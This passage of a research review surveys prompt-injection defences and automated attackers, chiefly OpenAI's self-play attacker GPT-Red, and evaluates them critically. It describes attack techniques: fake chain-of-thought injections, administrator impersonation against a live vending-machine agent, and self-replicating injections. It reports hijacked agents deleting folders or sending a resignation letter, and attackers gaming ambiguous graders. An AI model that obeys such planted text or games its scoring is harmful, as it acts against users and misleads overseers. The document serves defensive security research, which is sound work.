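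Later researchers have used stricter automated judging. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) found in *SecOPD* that a benchmark's official test, which looks for a particular word in the reply, was unreliable. They kept the word as a first check, then asked two language models three times each whether the attack had worked. They counted an attack as successful only if all six answers were yes, and people audited a sample. This rule guards against false successes but can miss real ones, so it tends to make a defence look a little better.

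### How the defences' authors responded

The most direct reply came from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025). In the current version of *Meta-SecAlign*, they acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, such as Nasr's search. They now describe the model as a first step and say that prompt injection is not solved.

Some of them then worked on a replacement with Chawin Sitawarin, who had built Nasr's search attack. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify two weaknesses in the older model's training. One is that it learned only from simple, fixed attacks. Nasr's team had reached the same conclusion, arguing that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the model throughout training. SecPO does this by having a language model try up to 240 candidate injections for each training example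 to find a strong one.

The other weakness is in the loss. Meta-SecAlign's training discouraged the model from moving away from its undefended version, to keep it useful. But this applied to inputs containing injections, where the undefended version behaves badly. SecPO compares the model with an ideal reference that behaves as if the injection weren't there:

π_ideal(y | input with injection) = π_undefended(y | same input without it)

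For the assistant that summarises a soup recipe, the right-hand side is how the undefended model would summarise the recipe without the line about turnips. The researchers can compute this in training because they inserted the line themselves.

With both changes, Nasr's search succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. In a further test with three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, down from 94.0%. The first result may overstate the defence's robustness because the training attacks resemble Nasr's search. In both, a language model rewrites injections after seeing how earlier ones did. The second result is more reassuring because it also covers attackers trained with reinforcement learning.

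Peng and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, show how much the choice of test matters. They tested Meta-SecAlign's training method on the open model Qwen3.6-27B with three kinds of attack. Fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a simple attack adapted to the model's chat format succeeded 5.5% of the time, and PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attacker, succeeded 94.0% of the time within ten attempts. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a strong one. Peng and colleagues' own defence, which gives the model feedback on each token of its reply, reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%.

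Genetic search also remains one of the harder tests for a defence. He et al. tried six adaptive attacks on RETA, the defence that checks its actions against the user's request. Genetic search did best, succeeding 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Willison had doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. These newer results are much better than those of 2025, but the defences' inventors produced them. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, a test can show that a defence is broken but never prove that it is robust, so a 9% rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

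### Later contests between people and machines

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) combines human and algorithmic attacks, which avoids the problem of comparing them. It tests a defence that turns outside text into an image before the model reads it. The attacks came from an AI agent that searches for whole injection templates, a reinforcement-learning method based on AutoInject, and seven paid experts who worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The team replayed every attack on six models and counted a case as broken if any attack worked.

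| Model | Attacks as text | Attacks as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pooling attacks suits a developer who wants to know how weak a system is, regardless of who finds the weakness. Variety helps, because an attacker that breaks only a few cases still contributes if no other attacker broke them. The strongest models resisted most of the combined attacks even as plain text, so the near-total failures of 2025 no longer apply to every model.

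Zhang and colleagues also retested DataSentinel with three templates found by their search agent. At least one template succeeded in 59% to 70% of cases on three newer models, compared with 71% to 88% with no defence. They hadn't tailored the templates to DataSentinel, so an attack adapted to it would probably do better.

Comparing automated attacks with human ones also requires counting human attempts consistently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public competition against 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. The organisers distinguish attempts, which participants could make without an automated verdict, from submissions, which participants sent for judging. Counting only submissions would make people look more efficient than they were. The organisers also shuffled the models' names for each participant so that they wouldn't all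 pick the same targets.

Wallace and colleagues directly compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and found that GPT-Red had a higher average success rate. They caution that this doesn't make it better than people at everything.

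## GPT-Red: self-play training at the scale of a production model

GPT-Red is the strongest counterexample to the claim that automated adversaries are rigid. Most earlier attackers were small models that trained against one or two targets and settled on one technique. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. They also mixed in some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that the attacker wouldn't lose general skills such as following instructions.

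### What the attacker controls and what it sees

Most of GPT-Red's training scenarios started as ordinary tasks for OpenAI's production models, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. The team interrupts a task at a point where the model receives outside text and lets GPT-Red edit that text. GPT-Red can change one search result, one email or a few unimportant files, but it can't edit protected files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Each scenario also sets a goal, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a folder. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules.

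In other scenarios the injection is direct. The developer gives the target a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red writes a lower-priority message that tries to make the target break it.

GPT-Red's input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text that it is about to change, so it can write one injection for a recipe and another for a bank statement. OpenAI's 2024 attacker and RL-Hammer received neither, so they could not adapt their injections in this way.

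GPT-Red can also practise its attacks on the defender. It writes attacks and code in a terminal, and a tool runs an attack and returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's words and comments from a judge. GPT-Red then edits the attack and tries again. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities, and in another it wrote a program to test several versions of an attack five times each.

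Wallace and colleagues measured how much practice helps by giving the tool to an attacker model with no special training. With the same number of queries, revising an attack after each result worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

### How a round of training runs

In each round of self-play:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker.
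2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The practice attempts don't count.
3. The system checks the submitted attack. If it breaks the rules, GPT-Red earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task.
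6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As in RETA, the defender has to finish the task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

Jailbreaks need a different reward because there is often no single action to check for. A judge scores how close the reply is to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. The team rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

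### Why improving defenders should force variety

The published reward doesn't pay GPT-Red for variety, so any pressure to vary its attacks has to come from the defenders.

An attacker that trains against a fixed homework helper ends up using only its best technique, such as having a character do the swearing. If the helper is also training, it learns to resist that technique. Once the technique works only 20% of the time, the attacker does better by asking for a history of rude words, which works 60% of the time.

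This makes the attacker change techniques over time, but it may still use only one at any moment. It could also cycle through the same techniques if the helper forgot about pirates while learning about history. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers from each stage of training against defenders from every stage. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, including early ones, so the attacker didn't seem to be forgetting what it had learned.

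Training against several defenders also pushes the attacker to find out which one it is facing and adapt. For example, suppose one homework helper is weak against characters, another against history and a third against begging. The right technique works 90% of the time on each, and the wrong ones work 10% of the time. An attacker that always uses characters succeeds 37% of the time on average, while one that first identifies the helper can succeed 90% of the time. But if some other technique works on all three 95% of the time, the attacker can use that every time and has no reason to adapt. The defenders therefore need different weaknesses, and the team says that models which strongly resist different kinds of attack are especially useful.

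The team's early experiments fit this account. When the attacker faced a single defender, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, much as attackers did in the smaller co-training studies at Microsoft. Training the attacker against a fixed defender made it good against that defender but worse against others, and more likely to collapse. The paper gives no figures for either result.

In a more direct test, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Successful attacks didn't always transfer, so the team concluded that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

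That only partly answers the question, because attacks on two models can use the same technique and still fail to transfer if their wording is specific to each model. RL-Hammer's attacks also transferred unevenly, although each of its attackers had more or less one technique. The test shows that GPT-Red was not relying on one string for every defender, but it doesn't show how many techniques GPT-Red would find against a single defender, which is what that model's developer needs to know.

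### How varied the attacks are

Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even when GPT-Red attacks the same scenario repeatedly, but they base this on reading the attacks. They publish no count of techniques and no measure like the one Tava used to follow an attacker through training, which is surprising because they list diversity among their main goals. Reading the attacks is a reasonable method, given that RL-Hammer gamed every automatic measure, but they don't say how many they read or how they chose them.

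The paper prints eight randomly chosen attacks, and they fit the users' tasks well. One attack concerned registration fees for a children's flag-football camp when the user wanted an agenda for the camp, and another, in a task to build a web page, was disguised as a fault in that project's own software checks. An attacker with a fixed template could not have written these. But at least three of the eight use the same technique.

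OpenAI's own tests show another sign of narrowing. To measure how well models resist direct injections, the team used five collections of attacks from its trained attackers. Three came from training runs that had each specialised in one kind of attack, and a fourth came from a run against ten defenders. So individual runs could still settle on a speciality, as RL-Hammer's did, and OpenAI got variety partly by pooling attacks from different runs.

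According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red responds well to examples or general advice about which strategy to use. This gives it a practical advantage over an attacker that has collapsed, because a tester who has seen enough of one technique can ask GPT-Red for another without retraining it. Bullwinkel's team had suggested varying the attacker's instructions for this purpose but had not tried it.

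### 84% against 13%

The best-known result comes from attacks on GPT-5.1 in a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Some of this gap comes from practice on the target. A prompted GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without trying it out did about as well as the human testers. With the practice tool it did much better. GPT-Red did better still, even when both had used the tool the same number of times, so its training made a difference beyond the extra attempts.

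The meaning of the 13% is also unclear. The announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. If 13% is the average over individual human attacks, it is a poor measure of what the whole crowd could do. Twenty independent attacks with a 13% chance each would together break a scenario 94% of the time. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, where people did better than an automated search, a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it.

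GPT-Red therefore does much better on these scenarios than a typical human entry, and is probably much cheaper to run again. The result doesn't show that it would find more attacks than several hundred people working on the same system would. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of training. The target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, and the attackers had to make it leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red competed with a prompted GPT-5.5, the model it had started from. Both could choose which scenarios to attack and apply what they learned in one to the others. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red broke harder ones and used fewer tokens. The comparison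 covers only ten scenarios, though each attacker made three separate runs.

### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system. Vendy, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals:

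- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and at the time of the announcement new safeguards were being tested.

This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real product. Earlier transfer tests mostly moved attacks between models within a benchmark, where the rest of the system stayed the same. However, the simulation closely matched the real deployment, and an outside attacker would rarely have such a copy. The published attack used a known technique, posing as a trusted administrator, so it shows that GPT-Red can adapt an existing method to an unfamiliar business.

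### Attack classes that trained attackers found first

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection that OpenAI named "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. According to OpenAI's announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained using GPT-Red.

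The class appeared only later in training, after the attacker had moved on from simple attempts to override its target's instructions. That fits the idea that as defenders improve, they push the attacker toward attacks that are harder to find. It also counters one of the complaints about automated search, since Nasr's team had noticed no completely new strategy in what their own search produced.

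Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found the same attack at about the same time as GPT-Red. GPT-Red's discovery was still independent, but the overlap suggests that the technique was within reach of human researchers. One of the specialised training runs then concentrated on this class of attack, so an attacker family that was inventive enough to find a technique could still use it repetitively.

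OpenAI had made a similar claim about an earlier attacker, which it trained with reinforcement learning to test the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. CyberScoop reports that the attacker sent each injection to a simulator, which predicted how the agent would respond. The aim was to find attacks that led the agent through a long series of harmful steps, whereas simpler tests only try to trigger one unwanted action. In an example from Gizmodo, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

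OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent and added safeguards because the attacker had found a new class of injection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. The resignation letter is a new kind of damage but not necessarily a new technique, since an attacker can look inventive because someone has given it an interesting goal.

The same question arises with the self-replicating injections that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. Such an injection gets an agent to do something for the attacker and to copy the injection into its output, where another agent might read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The agent replied in Spanish, as the hidden text instructed, and quoted the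 entire email, so the reply also contained the injection.

In another test, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file. All of this happened in simulation. Cross points out that the examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not the injection spreading along a chain of agents.

The researchers, not the attacker, came up with the idea of replication. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report that quotes OpenAI's post at length, explains that they added to GPT-Red's usual goals a requirement that the target repeat the injection where others could see it, and left the attacker to work out how. An attacker in GPT-Red's style, built on the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks against a target of the same size. GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the most elaborate attack, which led the target through a chain of Slack messages. Self-play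 training evidently wasn't necessary for that one, although it may have made the others easier to find.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI has trained its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-5.6 was the first trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

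The size of the remaining risk depends heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Fake Chain-of-Thought benchmark | 4.1% (GPT-5.1: 94.8%) |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one marking error |

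The failure rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, is very low, but it covers only direct injections. The fourth row better shows what happens when attacks differ from those in training. For one of these tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training. These tests are deliberately hard, and some marking errors make a perfect score impossible, but attacks from some of the held-out collections still succeeded a substantial share of the time.

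The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks because the human attacks were written in 2025 against older models, and nobody has adapted them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI says in its announcement that the gains didn't come from refusing more requests. The company says GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that it also tested the model for unnecessary refusals.

It is harder to say how much of the gain GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and the team did not publish results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model as defenders against three attackers: one that only followed a prompt, one that could also practise on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker was the most robust to direct injections it had not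 seen. That is reasonable evidence for the method, although it comes from a much smaller run.

### Resisting one's own training attacker

GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6. In the later tests, it could try each attack on GPT-5.6 and revise it, but its weights stayed fixed. It had learned its attack patterns on older models, and GPT-5.6 had learned to resist them.

GPT-5 looked nearly immune to RL-Hammer until Wen's team trained an attacker on GPT-5 itself. GPT-Red is far more adaptable than RL-Hammer, so training a new attacker would probably make less difference, but a low attack success rate with an old attacker still doesn't rule out a weakness that a new one would find.

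The obvious test is to train a fresh attacker against GPT-5.6, preferably with a different starting model and different training scenarios. OpenAI already plans to do part of this, because its method depends on using each new model as a harder opponent for the next attacker. The company reports in its announcement that further self-play has already found new threats that can break existing models, and that training on them helps. Results from a series of new attackers would be more informative than the 0.05% figure, especially if each attacker needed much more computing than the last to find anything.

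An attacker from another team would also test for weaknesses that GPT-Red may miss, because GPT-Red and its defenders share a developer, much of their training and assumptions about what an attack looks like. Self-play can't reveal a trick that neither GPT-Red nor GPT-5.6 comes across. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training in attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's results on injections are weak evidence of how well it resists any of these.

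### Why OpenAI keeps the attacker and still uses people

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. The company says it deliberately trained the model in malicious skills and keeps it separate from released models so that attackers don't get those skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, says GPT-Red works too well to release, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes.

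Not releasing GPT-Red seems sensible, but it limits research. Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 to check whether it is as strong a defender as OpenAI reports, but they can't run GPT-Red fifty times on one scenario and count its techniques, the experiment that would settle how rigid it is. Press coverage doesn't provide this evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), for example, explains how the system works and notes that it runs far more attacks than a human team could. OpenAI could publish a sample of repeated attacks on a few harmless goals, labelled by technique, without releasing the model.

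Some outside commentators doubt that training alone can solve the problem. According to Cross, they want companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages, and to restrict what the tools for these actions accept. Such limits would help even against an attack that no attacker model has found. OpenAI doesn't treat GPT-Red as sufficient either. It still uses human and third-party testers, other safeguards and live monitoring, and The Decoder reports that the company has admitted prompt injection may never disappear completely.

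Human testers can look for routes into the product that the developers have overlooked, or think of new kinds of harm, as OpenAI's researchers did with replication. Self-play leaves this work out because the training setup specifies where GPT-Red's attack will go and what it should achieve.

People also have to check the scoring. In one training scenario, the developer's rules forbade symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the marking program counted that answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. A defender that trained on enough of these cases might learn to be wary of people who write in Chinese.
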